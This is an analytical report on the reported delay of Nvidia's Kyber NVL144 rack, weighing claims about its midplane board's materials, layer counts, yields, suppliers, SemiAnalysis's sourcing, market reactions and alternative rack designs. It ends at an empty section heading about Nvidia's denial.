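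PTFE absorbs very little energy, and boards can use it without cloth, but ordinary PTFE is difficult to work with because it is soft and drilling leaves burrs. 长庚星夜君 (2026), in *CCL*, reposted the June broker's note from GF Securities, which says Nvidia chose PTFE as the core material for Rubin Ultra's backplane after M9 with quartz cloth failed to meet the electrical targets. The note also says a stiffer, silica-filled version of PTFE had passed electrical tests and checks of whether factories could mass-produce it. GF Securities wrote for investors and relied on supply-chain contacts, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed any of this.

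### Does the board really have 78 layers?

The 78-layer figure is older than the board Huang showed in March 2026. In October 2025, Zhitongcaijing's *Nvidia Confirms a New Wave in the PCB Industry Using M9 Materials* (2025) relayed industry news that Rubin Ultra would use three 26-layer boards pressed into one 78-layer board. At the time, Nvidia had shown only the prototype with four midplanes. Each board in the March design serves twice as many GPUs, yet the reported number of layers stayed the same. Either suppliers already knew about the new design in October, or later articles were repeating a number for a board that Nvidia had since replaced.

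As of June 2026, Nvidia apparently hadn't settled the midplane's design. According to the GF Securities note, it was considering combinations of materials with 78 and 108 layers and would probably decide in July. If so, suppliers didn't yet know how many layers to make for a rack planned for 2027.

A much higher layer count for Kyber's board, 156, appeared in November 2026, when SemiAnalysis described Kessel, a rack that SpaceX is developing around Nvidia's chips. 财联社's *绕过英伟达采购其他周边组件！SpaceX据悉正在自研AI机架* (2026) gives that figure in a comparison with Kessel. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX develops its own ‘Kessel’ rack-scale system featuring 72 Nvidia Rubin GPUs* reports that Kessel replaces the NVLink cables of a Vera Rubin rack with an 84-layer board.

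| Date | Reported by | Layers in Kyber's midplane | Main material |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Zhitongcaijing | 78 | M9 |
| March 2026 | gmt8press | 78 | M9 with quartz cloth, perhaps PTFE later |
| June 2026 | GF Securities, via 长庚星夜君 | 78 or 108 | PTFE, perhaps mixed with M9 |
| July 2026 | 龙 | 78 | M9 with quartz cloth and PTFE |
| November 2026 | SemiAnalysis, via 财联社 | 156 | M9 |

The new figure of 156 might be the total for Kyber's two midplanes, since it is twice 78. Kessel's 72 GPUs need 5,184 pairs, the same number as one Kyber midplane carries, so it would make sense for Kessel's board and a Kyber midplane to have similar numbers of layers.

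But according to IT之家's *曝SpaceX探索服务器机架层“去英伟达化* (2026), SemiAnalysis presented Kessel's lower layer count as an advantage because fewer layers make the board easier to manufacture, although they require a better laminate, M10. That argument works only if a single Kyber board has more than 84 layers. Nvidia may have doubled the number of layers since the spring, or merged the two midplanes into one. The public reports don't settle the layer count, and the most common figure, 78, is unconfirmed.

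The reported area is doubtful too. Server racks are usually about 60 centimetres wide. If Kyber is that wide, a board of one square metre would have to be at least 1.7 metres tall, which leaves little room for a second board above or below it. The reported area may be the total for both boards.

### Comparable boards

Nvidia's suppliers already make boards with many layers of M9. *Taiwan CCL makers ride Nvidia's M9 shift* (Wang, 2026) reports that AI servers are moving to 52-layer boards. SEMIVISION describes a 52-layer board for LPX, Nvidia's rack of Groq chips. TrendForce (2025) wrote in November that some boards in Rubin servers, including a midplane, would have up to 104 layers of M9-class material. It didn't say that this was Kyber's midplane, and Vera Rubin servers have their own midplane.

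OKI has gone further, with boards for machines that test memory chips before they are cut from the wafer. OKI (2025) announced a 124-layer board, up from 108, within a thickness limit of 7.6 millimetres. I-Connect007's *OKI Develops 180-Layer, 15 mm PCB for AI Semiconductor Test Equipment* (2026) explains that a single board had stopped there because, in a thicker one, the impedance of the vias is harder to control, the vias interfere with the layers that supply power, and drills can't make fine, deep holes accurately enough.

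OKI reached 180 layers by making three 60-layer boards and joining their vias with a conductive paste. Each board stays within the limits of ordinary manufacturing. Building Kyber's midplane from three sections is attractive for the same reason. OKI planned to begin mass production in October 2026.

So 78 layers alone shouldn't make the board impossible to build. At OKI's spacing, a 78-layer board would fit within the 7.6-millimetre limit, while a 156-layer board would be 9 to 13 millimetres thick and would need something like OKI's joining method. But test equipment sells in much smaller numbers than server racks, so a manufacturer can spend more time on each board and discard more of them.

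### How small faults add up

The share of boards that work is called the yield. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each layer has a 99% chance of being sound and that faults in different layers are independent. A board of 78 layers then works with probability

0.99⁷⁸ ≈ 0.46

More than half of the boards would be scrap. If each layer were sound 99.9% of the time, the yield would be 92%.

| Layers | Yield if 99% of layers are sound | Yield if 99.9% are sound |
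|---|---|---|
| 26 | 77% | 97% |
| 78 | 46% | 92% |
| 84 | 43% | 92% |
| 156 | 21% | 86% |

Doubling a board's area lowers its yield as much as doubling its number of layers. If faults occur at random across a sheet, a sheet twice as large is sound only if both halves are, so its chance of being sound drops from 0.99 to 0.99². A 78-layer board of double the area would have a yield of 0.99¹⁵⁶, or 21%, the same as a board of the original size with 156 layers. If the boards doubled in size when Nvidia went from four midplanes to two, each one became much more likely to be defective.

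Testing the three sections before the final pressing avoids much of this waste. At a 99% yield per layer, 77% of the 26-layer sections are good. Without testing the sections first, a factory would have to make 219 boards from 657 sections to get 100 working boards. If it tests the sections and presses only good ones together, it needs 300 good sections and has to make about 390. That is 41% less material for the same output, assuming that the tests catch every fault and the final pressing never fails.

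In practice, the final pressing can fail. If it ruins one board in five, 80% of the boards made from tested sections would work, compared with 37% of those made from untested ones. Each failure would also waste three good sections.

Holes drilled after the final pressing carry the same risk. If a board has 20,000 such holes and one in 100,000 is bad, about 82% of boards have no bad holes. If one in a million is bad, about 98% of boards have none. Testing the sections earlier can't prevent these faults, which appear when the board is at its most expensive.

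Real faults aren't fully independent. A badly set press can spoil many layers of the same board at once, which ruins fewer boards than the same number of faults spread across several boards. The calculation is therefore only a guide to how quickly yield can fall, not a prediction of the Kyber midplane's yield.

### Who would make it?

Nvidia doesn't disclose who makes its boards, and most of the suppliers' names come from brokers and the trade press. ksinq, a site for investors, says the market links the Chinese company WUS Printed Circuit to 78-layer M9 boards, but warns that primary sources rarely confirm such claims.

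GF Securities expected China's Shengyi Technology to be the main supplier of PTFE laminate, and Taiwan's Taiflex, which was still qualifying its product, to be the second. It estimated the market for Kyber's laminate in 2027 at 8 billion yuan, which is at least 3.2 million sheets at its price of up to 2,500 yuan per sheet. It expected mass production of midplane products to begin from the end of 2026, so suppliers would have to produce a new and difficult material in bulk almost immediately.

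The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo (Guo Mingqi) described a different material and a later date. According to Wallstreetcn's *Tianfeng's Guo Mingqi* (2026), he said in March that Nvidia was testing M10 laminate from three suppliers, two of them Chinese, for uses including the backplanes of Rubin Ultra and Feynman. He expected mass production in the second half of 2027, which would leave little time to build racks that year.

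The midplane's yield isn't public. Victory Giant, a Chinese company, supplies 70% of Nvidia's circuit boards, according to 陳 (2025). An 85% yield figure for the company covers boards built up in five or six stages, with laser-drilled holes 0.076 millimetres wide. Lasers make shallow holes between neighbouring layers, so the figure is little guide to the yield from drilling through a board several millimetres thick.

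## What did SemiAnalysis report, and on what evidence?

SemiAnalysis made its claims in six posts on X on Sunday 5 July, US time. Some articles date the thread to 6 July because it was already Monday morning in Asia. 龙 quoted most of the thread in Chinese that morning, and Tom's Hardware printed the opening post in English. 钛媒体's *PCB成关键瓶颈？* gives the main sentences in nearly the same words as 龙, so there is little doubt about what SemiAnalysis wrote.

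The thread covered much more than Kyber's date. SemiAnalysis stated some of its claims as fact, while others were predictions or conclusions.

| Claim | Kind | Reason SemiAnalysis gave |
|---|---|---|
| Kyber NVL144 is more than 12 months late and has moved to 2028 | stated fact | the midplane |
| The midplane is still hard to manufacture | stated fact | none |
| Nvidia has cancelled NVL72x2, a stopgap of two Oberon racks back to back | stated fact | cloud companies objected to the odd design and the work of running it |
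| Nvidia has cancelled the four-die Rubin Ultra | stated fact | manufacturing problems, in a post of 30 June |
| The remaining two-die version has about half the real performance | estimate | it is half the size |
| NVL576 will probably come late or in small numbers | forecast | problems with co-packaged optics |
| Nvidia will compensate by selling many more Oberon racks | forecast | none |
| AMD's MI500X or Google's TPUv8i Broadfly could overtake Rubin Ultra in domain size | inference | Nvidia has no proven way to enlarge Rubin Ultra's domain |

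Co-packaged optics (CPO) puts the parts that turn electrical signals into light inside the same package as the switch chip. Nvidia was expected to use it to connect the eight Oberon racks of an NVL576.

The 2028 date is also partly a forecast. Nvidia may already have moved Kyber to 2028 in its internal plans, but nobody could know in July 2026 when the racks would ship. The date is also imprecise. Huang had scheduled Rubin Ultra for the second half of 2027, so a delay of more than 12 months would push Kyber past July 2028 if it was due in July, and into 2029 if it was due in December. On Huang's schedule, a 2028 date therefore means the second half of that year.

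SemiAnalysis's claim of an opening for AMD and Google depends on several of its other claims. It reported that NVL72x2 had been cancelled and Kyber had moved to 2028, which would leave NVL576 as the only larger domain for 2027. It concluded that Nvidia had "no proven solution to expand the scale-up world size for Rubin Ultra". The word "proven" matters because SemiAnalysis allowed that Nvidia might sell a few NVL576 systems, which would give those customers a domain of 576 GPUs.

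### Who could have known?

None of the quoted posts names a supplier, a customer or a document. SemiAnalysis has described its methods only in general terms. 李 writes in *SemiAnalysis：英伟达Rubin平台的冰与火* that the firm builds its Accelerator Model, a paid forecast of AI chip production, by comparing information from materials suppliers, chip factories, component makers and server manufacturers. It then checks the result against what large cloud companies and AI laboratories buy and install.

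Contacts like these could plausibly have known whether most of the July claims were true. Board and laminate makers would know whether test boards had failed or Nvidia had moved its orders. Cloud companies would know whether they had rejected NVL72x2. But a board maker might not know whether Nvidia had a second supplier or a simpler design in reserve. SemiAnalysis was therefore better placed to learn whether the midplane had problems than to judge how long Nvidia would take to fix them.

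The firm also has a commercial interest in attracting attention. SemiAnalysis sells a component-by-component model of the Vera Rubin rack that covers its circuit boards, laminates and connectors, and the July thread ended by pointing to consequences for suppliers of memory, boards and servers. A dramatic public post advertises that research, which may help explain why this one opened with "MASSIVE DELAY". But many of the firm's customers work in the industry and can ask their own suppliers, so a false report could cost it business.

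*曝英伟达4芯片Rubin Ultra“发布仅三个月后就遭取消”引热议* (龙) reports that some X users responded to the 30 June post by accusing SemiAnalysis of acting as a mouthpiece for AMD and other rivals, and that one alleged it had bet against Nvidia's shares. The article gives no evidence of such a bet. 李 reports that on the same day SemiAnalysis forecast that Nvidia's data centre computing revenue for the second half of its 2027 financial year would be about 20% above Wall Street's consensus, which a firm trying to talk the shares down would be unlikely to publish.

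SemiAnalysis has reported a delay to a major Nvidia product before, and was partly right. In August 2024, it wrote that Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC, would not be able to supply as many Blackwell chips as Nvidia wanted, partly because TSMC was still converting factories to a newer packaging method. Blackwell did have production problems, and Nvidia said later that month that it had changed the chip's design to improve yields. SemiAnalysis also wrote that Nvidia was effectively cancelling its boards with eight B100 or B200 GPUs, apart from small early volumes, but cloud companies rented out eight-GPU B200 servers in 2025.

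### What SemiAnalysis had written earlier

On 24 March, a week after Huang's keynote, Patel and colleagues still listed Kyber NVL144 among the racks for Rubin Ultra. The list had no dates and no warning about the midplane. Either the midplane problem became apparent between late March and early July, or SemiAnalysis learned of it only then.

SemiAnalysis changed its view of NVL576 much less. It had already expected only small numbers in March, so only the possible delay was new in July. Several articles still presented the whole forecast as a new setback.

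In June, SemiAnalysis forecast delays to two technologies connected with these racks, according to Coinlive, which relayed a report from the Chinese news site Odaily. The firm expected large-scale shipments of Nvidia's 800-volt power system to slip to 2028. It said mass production of co-packaged optics could slip to 2028 or 2029 because of cost, poor yields when attaching the optical parts, and the difficulty of integrating them with the chips. It also expected schedule pressure on companies supplying power systems, switches and optical modules for Rubin Ultra and Kyber.

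The power forecast is consistent with a Kyber delay, since Nvidia had expected 800-volt data centres to reach full production alongside the rack. But it doesn't independently confirm the July claim, because the same firm made both forecasts, perhaps from the same contacts, and may already have assumed in June that Kyber would be late.

Morgan Stanley accepted the June note's claim of a delay to co-packaged optics but not its claim of a delay to 800-volt power, according to a 10 June Wallstreetcn headline linked from 李's article. This gives some outside support to the doubts about NVL576, but not to the claim about Kyber, which uses copper for all its NVLink connections.

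### Did anyone else report the delay?

Within two days, many outlets had carried the Kyber story, but nearly all of their reports came from one SemiAnalysis thread. The Next Web and TechNews' *SemiAnalysis 再爆 Kyber 延後，輝達否認* (2026) both trace CNBC's report to SemiAnalysis. Bloomberg also cited SemiAnalysis in its coverage of the fall in Asian shares, according to 凤凰网's *亚洲科技股全线杀跌，原因找到了* (2026). On 10 July, the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES ran Li's *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (2026), which also attributed the midplane problem to SemiAnalysis.

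DIGITIMES did have its own sources for an earlier article, *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026), on 7 July. It cited people in Taiwan's supply chain who thought the issue was unlikely to change Nvidia's chip roadmap, its dominance or the global server supply chain. These people were independent of SemiAnalysis, but they were judging how much a delay would matter, which they could do without knowing whether it was real.

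Better independent evidence on the midplane came before the thread. The June note from GF Securities described failed materials and an undecided layer count, and Ming-Chi Kuo forecast in March that a laminate for the board would reach mass production only in the second half of 2027. Both support the claim that the midplane was difficult and unfinished, but neither supports the 2028 date. GF Securities expected midplane production to begin at the end of 2026.

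The cancellation of the four-die Rubin Ultra has the strongest support outside SemiAnalysis. TechPowerUp wrote about the chip's packaging on 31 March. According to 龙, Global Semi Research reported that with four dies arranged in a square, the base of the package bent in several directions, so the dies couldn't make full contact with it. Wccftech reported a change from four dies to two because of warping and low yields. These accounts may share a source, but they don't depend on the July thread.

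Several X users complained that the cancellation was already three months old when SemiAnalysis posted about it on 30 June. If they were right, Nvidia dropped the chip within weeks of the March keynote, rather than three months later as SemiAnalysis implied.

Wccftech also expected Nvidia to put four of the smaller GPUs on each Kyber blade and so keep the performance it had first announced, while SemiAnalysis estimated that about half of that performance would be lost. Both could seem right because the two designs have the same number of dies per blade but not per rack. A blade in the 2025 prototype would have held two four-die GPUs, and one in the March 2026 layout would hold four two-die GPUs, so each has eight dies. But the newer rack has half as many blades, so it would have roughly half the computing power, as SemiAnalysis said, unless each die is much faster than planned.

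### Mistakes in the retelling

Tom's Hardware wrote that the midplane connects eight Oberon racks, but it seems to have merged two sentences from SemiAnalysis. According to 龙's transcription, SemiAnalysis blamed Kyber's delay on the midplane in one sentence and described the eight-rack NVL576 in the next. Readers of the merged version could conclude that the faulty midplane also delays NVL576, which doesn't use it.

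Tom's Hardware also concluded that no Rubin Ultra domain in 2027 could be larger than today's 72 GPUs. This is a stronger claim than SemiAnalysis made, since SemiAnalysis left open the possibility of a few NVL576 systems.

The best-known figures for the midplane, including the 78-layer count, come from the unnamed trade analyses. They are easy to mistake for part of the thread because 龙 introduces them with "according to the above technical analysis" soon after quoting SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis's own count, in November, was 156 layers.

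Other articles changed how certain the claims were. TechNews, citing CNBC, wrote that Kyber might be more than a year late and would arrive in 2028 at the earliest. SemiAnalysis had stated the delay without a "might" and had given 2028 as the new date, not the earliest one. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* said that Nvidia "plans" to make up the shortfall with Oberon racks, but this was SemiAnalysis's prediction, and Nvidia had announced no such plan.

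The thread concerned scale-up, though The Decoder also wrote that Nvidia lacked a proven way to scale Rubin Ultra "to very large systems", and 凤凰网 referred to doubts about Nvidia's "scale-out" roadmap. A late Kyber rack doesn't stop customers from connecting thousands of Rubin Ultra GPUs over the scale-out network.

### How did share prices react?

Asian suppliers' shares fell on Monday 6 July. Ibiden, a Japanese circuit-board maker whose largest customer is Nvidia, dropped by as much as 10%. Kingboard Laminates fell 18% in Hong Kong, Elite Material 10% in Taiwan and Samsung Electro-Mechanics 11% in South Korea, according to The Decoder. Nvidia's own shares "barely moved", according to The Next Web, which gave no figure.

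Shares in some of these suppliers had already risen sharply since the start of the year, Samsung Electro-Mechanics by more than 600% and Kingboard Laminates by more than 470%. If those gains were measured just before the fall, Samsung Electro-Mechanics shares still traded at about six times their January price after losing 11%.

Investors disagreed about how much the SemiAnalysis report contributed to the fall. Shawn Oh of NH Investment & Securities said the report had weakened technology shares across the region, 凤凰网 reports. Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, attributed the fall more to investors taking profits and moving money between sectors. Tan also mentioned caution before US markets reopened after the 4 July holiday, and a large US share listing by the memory maker SK Hynix that might draw money away. An MSCI index of the sector had already lost 8.5% over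 the previous two weeks.

Circuit-board makers led the decline, though, and the thread explains that better than general profit-taking does. A late Kyber rack would postpone orders for its unusual boards and laminates, while Nvidia could sell Oberon racks instead. That may be why the suppliers' shares fell and Nvidia's didn't. The falls show that investors took the report seriously, but they were reacting to the thread, so their selling isn't separate evidence that it was true. They also hadn't seen the denial that Tom's Hardware published at 4:10 p.m. Pacific time on 6 July, after that day's regular trading had ended in Asia and the United States.

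## What could Nvidia sell in 2027 without Kyber?

The simplest substitute for Kyber is Rubin Ultra in Oberon racks, which need neither a midplane nor optical switches. SemiAnalysis reported no delay to that combination. Nvidia can also keep selling Vera Rubin, since the reported delay doesn't affect the 2026 GPUs, as Tom's Hardware pointed out.

Either way, the domain would stay at 72 GPUs. How much a buyer would gain from the newer GPU depends on its size, which Nvidia has reportedly halved.

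### The two-die Rubin Ultra

The Rubin Ultra that Nvidia showed in March 2026 had four compute dies and a terabyte of HBM4E, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray*. HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, is made of stacks of memory chips next to the compute dies in the package. It is very difficult to connect four dies, each nearly as large as can be printed, and to cool them along with 16 memory stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*. The smaller version has two dies and eight stacks.

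If each stack holds as much as before, the smaller GPU would have about 512 gigabytes of memory. The ordinary Rubin also has two dies but only 288 gigabytes, so the clearest improvement would be in memory, which would rise from about 21 terabytes per Oberon rack to 37. Tom's Hardware also expects Nvidia to make the design somewhat faster to justify the upgrade.

SemiAnalysis estimated that the change to a dual-die design halves real performance. But Zuhair, in *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Reportedly Scaled Back to Dual-Die Design*, relays a report from the Taiwanese outlet Ctee that nothing is lost, because Nvidia will mount two of the smaller packages on one board.

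SemiAnalysis counted dies per package and Ctee counted dies per board, so neither count gives the total for a rack. Nvidia would need 288 two-die packages to match the original Kyber's 576 dies, but the March 2026 layout has room for 144.

Adding the other 144 packages would also cause problems in the network, because Kyber's switches have 144 ports each and none could connect directly to all 288 packages. If every package kept its 72 links, the midplanes would have to carry 20,736 pairs instead of 10,368. Two packages on a board could share one set of links, but each would then have half the NVLink bandwidth. Zuhair also wonders how Nvidia would find enough board space and remove the heat. Half the computing power is the more plausible figure for a Kyber rack in the March layout.

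Actual performance might fall by less than half on some work. The March design gave each GPU 3.6 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth, which is 0.9 terabytes per second per die with four dies and 1.8 with two. A model that spends much of its time exchanging data between GPUs could benefit from the extra bandwidth per die. But some data that would have moved between dies inside one package would have to travel over NVLink instead.

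### Two Oberon racks back to back

NVL72x2 would have matched Kyber's 144 GPUs without the midplane. Nvidia hasn't published the wiring, but the port counts suggest a simple arrangement. In a single Oberon rack, each GPU has two links to each of 36 switches. With two racks, each GPU could keep one link to each switch in its own rack and run the other to the matching switch in the other rack. Each of the 144 GPUs would then have one link to each of the 72 switches, as in Kyber.

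Half of the links, 5,184 pairs, would have to run between the cabinets. Oberon's NVLink cables are at the back of the rack, and copper reaches only a metre or two. That would explain why Nvidia planned to put the racks back to back.

According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia cancelled the design because cloud companies objected to its "odd design and heavy operational burden", as quoted by The Next Web. ServerNews' *NVIDIA откладывает выпуск стоек Kyber на год и отказывается от архитектуры NVL72×2* (2026) says the companies complained of inconvenience and excessive running costs. Shilov notes that SemiAnalysis didn't list specific objections, and suggests they might have concerned servicing, cooling, cabling or data centre layout.

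These guesses fit the design. Data centres normally leave an aisle behind a row of racks so that technicians can reach the cables and pipes, and placing two racks back to back would block that access. Repairs would also affect more GPUs. In the wiring sketched above, half of each GPU's links end in the other cabinet, so switching off one cabinet would halve the NVLink bandwidth of the 72 GPUs still running in the other. With two independent racks, an operator can shut one down and leave the other at full speed.

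Cloud companies have sometimes accepted machines that span two cabinets. According to ServerNews, Nvidia also dropped NVL36x2, a Blackwell system with 36 GPUs in each of two cabinets, but its partners eventually built one anyway. Each of those cabinets was half full, so it needed roughly half the power and cooling, which is useful in an older building. Both NVL72x2 cabinets would have been full, so the only benefit of the awkward layout would have been a larger domain.

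### Two Kyber racks side by side

In March, Patel and colleagues listed NVL288, an unannounced concept that links two Kyber racks, among the likely Rubin Ultra products. NVL288 contains Kyber's midplanes, so it can't replace Kyber if those midplanes are late.

It also has twice as many GPUs as a single layer of 144-port switches can connect. The 288-port switch that Patel and colleagues expected would connect them all in one layer.

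Without it, the links between the racks would have to be oversubscribed, meaning they couldn't carry everything the GPUs might send at once. Patel and colleagues suggest a layout similar to a "dragonfly" network, which has many links within each group of switches and fewer between groups. This would save cable. But if a model's experts were spread evenly over both racks, each GPU would send about half its data to the other rack, which holds 144 of the 287 other GPUs. A connection with less than half the GPUs' total bandwidth would then slow the whole system.

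### Eight racks and optical links

NVL576 doesn't depend on Kyber, since it links eight Oberon racks. A message to another rack would go over copper to a switch in its own rack, over fibre to a second layer of switches, and then to a switch in the destination rack. It would pass through three switches, compared with one in Kyber.

The second layer requires a lot of hardware. Nvidia hasn't given the number of switches, but it can be estimated for a system in which every GPU can send to other racks at full speed:

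- The 576 GPUs have 72 links each, or 41,472 in total.
- A switch in the first layer would use 72 ports for GPUs and 72 for fibre, so the system would need 41,472 / 72 = 576 of them.
- The second layer would receive 41,472 fibre links and would need 41,472 / 144 = 288 switches.

That makes 864 switches, three times as many as in eight separate Oberon racks. Nvidia could use fewer by reducing the bandwidth between racks, but that would make the system slower. Of the 575 other GPUs that each GPU can send data to, 504 are in other racks, so if traffic is spread evenly, about 88% of its data has to leave the rack.

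Ordinary plug-in optics would be very expensive at this scale. If each plug-in device carries eight links, the system would need 5,184 at each end of the fibre, or 10,368 in all. At the $1,000 and 30 watts that Huang quoted for each device in March 2025, they would cost about $10.4 million and draw 311 kilowatts. That is $18,000 and 540 watts per GPU, three times Huang's figures for the scale-out network.

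Nvidia has built Polyphe, a 576-GPU Blackwell prototype with plug-in optics. Patel and colleagues had earlier worked out a similar concept for Blackwell and found that the optics made the system too expensive to be worth owning. They thought Nvidia was much more likely to use co-packaged optics (CPO) for Rubin Ultra, though Nvidia hadn't confirmed this.

With CPO, the electrical signal travels only a short distance within the switch package before it becomes light. A plug-in device sits at the edge of the circuit board, so the signal must cross the board first, which takes more power. But operators can pull out and replace a broken plug-in device, while a fault inside the switch package is harder to repair. According to *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026), CPO products ready for deployment arrived only in 2025. Plug-in devices had remained the default because they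 are relatively cheap, familiar and built to common standards.

Forecasts for CPO in scale-up networks vary. gmt8press reports that SemiAnalysis expected large-scale use in 2029. In *Research|Commentary on Recent Discussion on CPO/800V HVDC Delay*, the research newsletter FUNDA (2026) called concerns about the schedule overdone, but the progress it described was in scale-out networks, where CPO is easier to introduce because they handle much less data per GPU.

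Nvidia's optical suppliers are also more optimistic than SemiAnalysis. According to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Optics Partners Say Co Packaged Optics Rollout Remains on Track*, Coherent expects revenue from scale-up CPO in 2027, and Lumentum, which makes lasers, expects to start shipping in volume for scale-up in the second half of that year. Nvidia has invested $2 billion in each company. But the same timetable puts the first customer deployments in 2028, so even if the suppliers are right, few customers are likely to have an NVL576 running in 2027.

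Shilov suggests that the same optical switches could join groups of GPUs into a smaller, 144-GPU domain without Kyber's midplane. If the domain spanned two Oberon racks and traffic were spread evenly, about half of it would cross between the racks, so the system would need a little over half as much fibre per GPU as NVL576. The racks could also stand apart, which would remove one likely objection to NVL72x2. But Nvidia would still need optical switches in volume, and Shilov notes that nobody outside the company knows whether they could match Kyber's bandwidth and latency.

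### How large each domain would be

The number of dies gives a rough comparison of the computing power in each domain. The memory figures below assume 1,024 gigabytes for a four-die Rubin Ultra and 512 for a two-die version.

| System | GPUs | Dies per GPU | Dies in domain | HBM (terabytes) | Reported status, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin, Oberon | 72 | 2 | 144 | 21 | in production |
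| Rubin Ultra, Oberon | 72 | 2 | 144 | 37 | no reported delay |
| Rubin Ultra, NVL72x2 | 144 | 2 | 288 | 74 | cancelled |
| Rubin Ultra, Kyber | 144 | 2 | 288 | 74 | moved to 2028 |
| Rubin Ultra, Kyber as announced | 144 | 4 | 576 | 147 | four-die GPU cancelled |
| Rubin Ultra, NVL288 | 288 | 2 | 576 | 147 | never announced |
| Rubin Ultra, NVL576 | 576 | 2 | 1,152 | 295 | late or in small volumes |

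By this count, a 2027 Oberon rack would have a quarter of the dies Nvidia originally planned for one Kyber domain, because it would hold half as many GPUs and each GPU would have two dies instead of four. Fixing the midplane would restore the planned number of GPUs per domain, but the domain would still have only half the planned dies.

Systems with the same number of dies can differ greatly in memory and bandwidth. Vera Rubin and Rubin Ultra both put 144 dies in an Oberon rack, but Rubin Ultra would have much more memory for models and long conversations. NVL288 has the same number of dies as the original Kyber but twice as many GPUs, so its GPUs have twice as many NVLink connections in total. Much of that bandwidth might be unusable between its two racks if the links there are oversubscribed. The table also doesn't show how fast each die is.

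Software affects how much of a domain is useful. In Kyber every GPU is equally close to every other, so a program can place a model's experts anywhere. In NVL576, a program that ignored the boundaries between racks would send more data than necessary through the second layer of switches. Engineers would have to keep the parts of a model that communicate most in the same rack. They would also have to decide what happens to a job on 576 GPUs when one rack fails.

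### What happens to Nvidia's revenue?

SemiAnalysis predicted that Nvidia would make up for Kyber's absence by selling many more Oberon racks. Two Oberon racks hold as many two-die GPUs as one Kyber rack, and four hold as many dies as the Kyber that Nvidia first announced. Tom's Hardware notes that the smaller GPU should cost less, but customers who need more systems to get the same number of dies could spend more overall.

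The prediction is plausible because the supply of chips, not racks, was limiting sales. Patel and colleagues wrote in March that TSMC's 3-nanometre output was capping the number of AI accelerators. A late midplane doesn't change how many dies TSMC can make. Nvidia can put those dies in Oberon racks and lose only the extra that buyers would have paid for a larger domain, as long as customers still want the dies.

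Public estimates of rack costs don't show how large that extra would be. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*, gives $7.8 million for the parts of a Vera Rubin NVL72, so four racks would come to $31.2 million. Bank of America put a Kyber rack at $41.6 million, according to MPAK (2026), in *Серверная ИИ-стойка Nvidia Стойка Kyber NVL144 будет иметь 340 ТБ памяти*. The two estimates cover different GPUs and may include different costs. Bank of America assumed 124.4 terabytes of HBM4E, or 864 gigabytes per GPU. That is closer to the four-die version than to the two-die one, so the bank may have priced a rack that Nvidia no longer intends to build.

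Nvidia's revenue was close to $100 billion a quarter in July 2026, according to TechNews' *輝達破除 Rubin Ultra 延遲傳聞，單季營收近千億美元大摩仍投資半導體首選* (2026), which summarised a Morgan Stanley note. At Bank of America's price, Nvidia would have to sell about 2,400 Kyber racks to match one quarter's revenue. SemiAnalysis's forecast for the second half of Nvidia's 2027 financial year is 20% above Wall Street's. That period ends in January 2027, months before Kyber was due, so the forecast doesn't show what losing Kyber would cost Nvidia, though it is sometimes quoted as reassurance about the delay.

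Selling several racks in place of one also means assembling and installing more of them. In October 2026, Nvidia gave its Vera Rubin rack and compute-tray designs to the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs* (Dotson, 2026) quotes Nvidia's Joe DeLaere as saying the industry's bottleneck was "how fast the world can manufacture and deploy AI factories". Shared designs should help more companies build Oberon racks, whether or not Kyber is delayed.

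### What would change for suppliers?

Makers of the midplane and its laminate would have to wait for orders, but other circuit-board makers could do well. Mujtaba puts the boards in a Vera Rubin rack at $116,730, up from $35,100 for Blackwell, so four racks would contain about $467,000 worth of boards. Cable makers would also keep their business, since two Oberon racks need 10,368 pairs of NVLink cable, as many as Kyber's switch blades do.

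The effect on memory makers depends on how many dies Nvidia sells. SemiAnalysis warned that halving the stacks per GPU from 16 to eight could affect the HBM market, but the four-die and two-die versions both have four stacks per die. If Nvidia uses the same number of dies in twice as many GPUs, it needs just as many stacks.

SemiAnalysis's June forecast of a delay to 800-volt equipment also covered sidecars, according to Longport. SemiAnalysis still expected 400-volt equipment to arrive on schedule in 2026. According to Coinlive, it was relatively positive on Amphenol, which makes connectors and cables, and on the power-equipment companies Vertiv and Legrand. It was more cautious about Lumentum and about Navitas and Wolfspeed, which make chips for high-voltage power conversion.

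Makers of plug-in optics could benefit if CPO is late, because customers would still need to connect their Oberon racks over the scale-out network. SemiAnalysis also thought some projects might move faster with near-package optics, which put the optical parts on the board beside the switch chip instead of inside its package.

### What about buildings designed for Kyber?

An operator can put Oberon racks in a building meant for Kyber, but they may not fit its floor plan. According to Nvidia, Foxconn described a 40-megawatt data centre in Taiwan at the October 2025 event where Nvidia's partners showed 800-volt equipment. If a site of that size could use all its power for computing, it could run 66 of the original 600-kilowatt Kyber racks. With a sidecar for each, they would take up 132 rack positions.

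Oberon racks with two-die GPUs might draw about 200 kilowatts each, based on the estimate for Vera Rubin. The same site could power 200 of them but would have only 132 positions, so they would use only 26 of its 40 megawatts. The operator would have to find more floor space or leave a third of the power unused. The site would have room for even fewer racks if some positions had to hold equipment that converts 800 volts to the 50 volts Oberon uses. A building planned around 600 kilowatts per rack might need changes even if a two-die Kyber arrived on time.

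A delay would be easier for operators who hadn't yet rebuilt for Kyber. Zuhair's *NVIDIA Unveils Development On 'Kyber' Rack-Scale Generation* explains that today's data centres usually supply racks with alternating current at 415 or 480 volts. Oberon already works with that supply. gmt8press reports that large cloud companies were questioning the 800-volt design in June, before SemiAnalysis reported the Kyber delay. For those companies, another year of Oberon would postpone an expensive conversion they already had doubts about.

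## What did Nvidia deny, and what did it leave unanswered?

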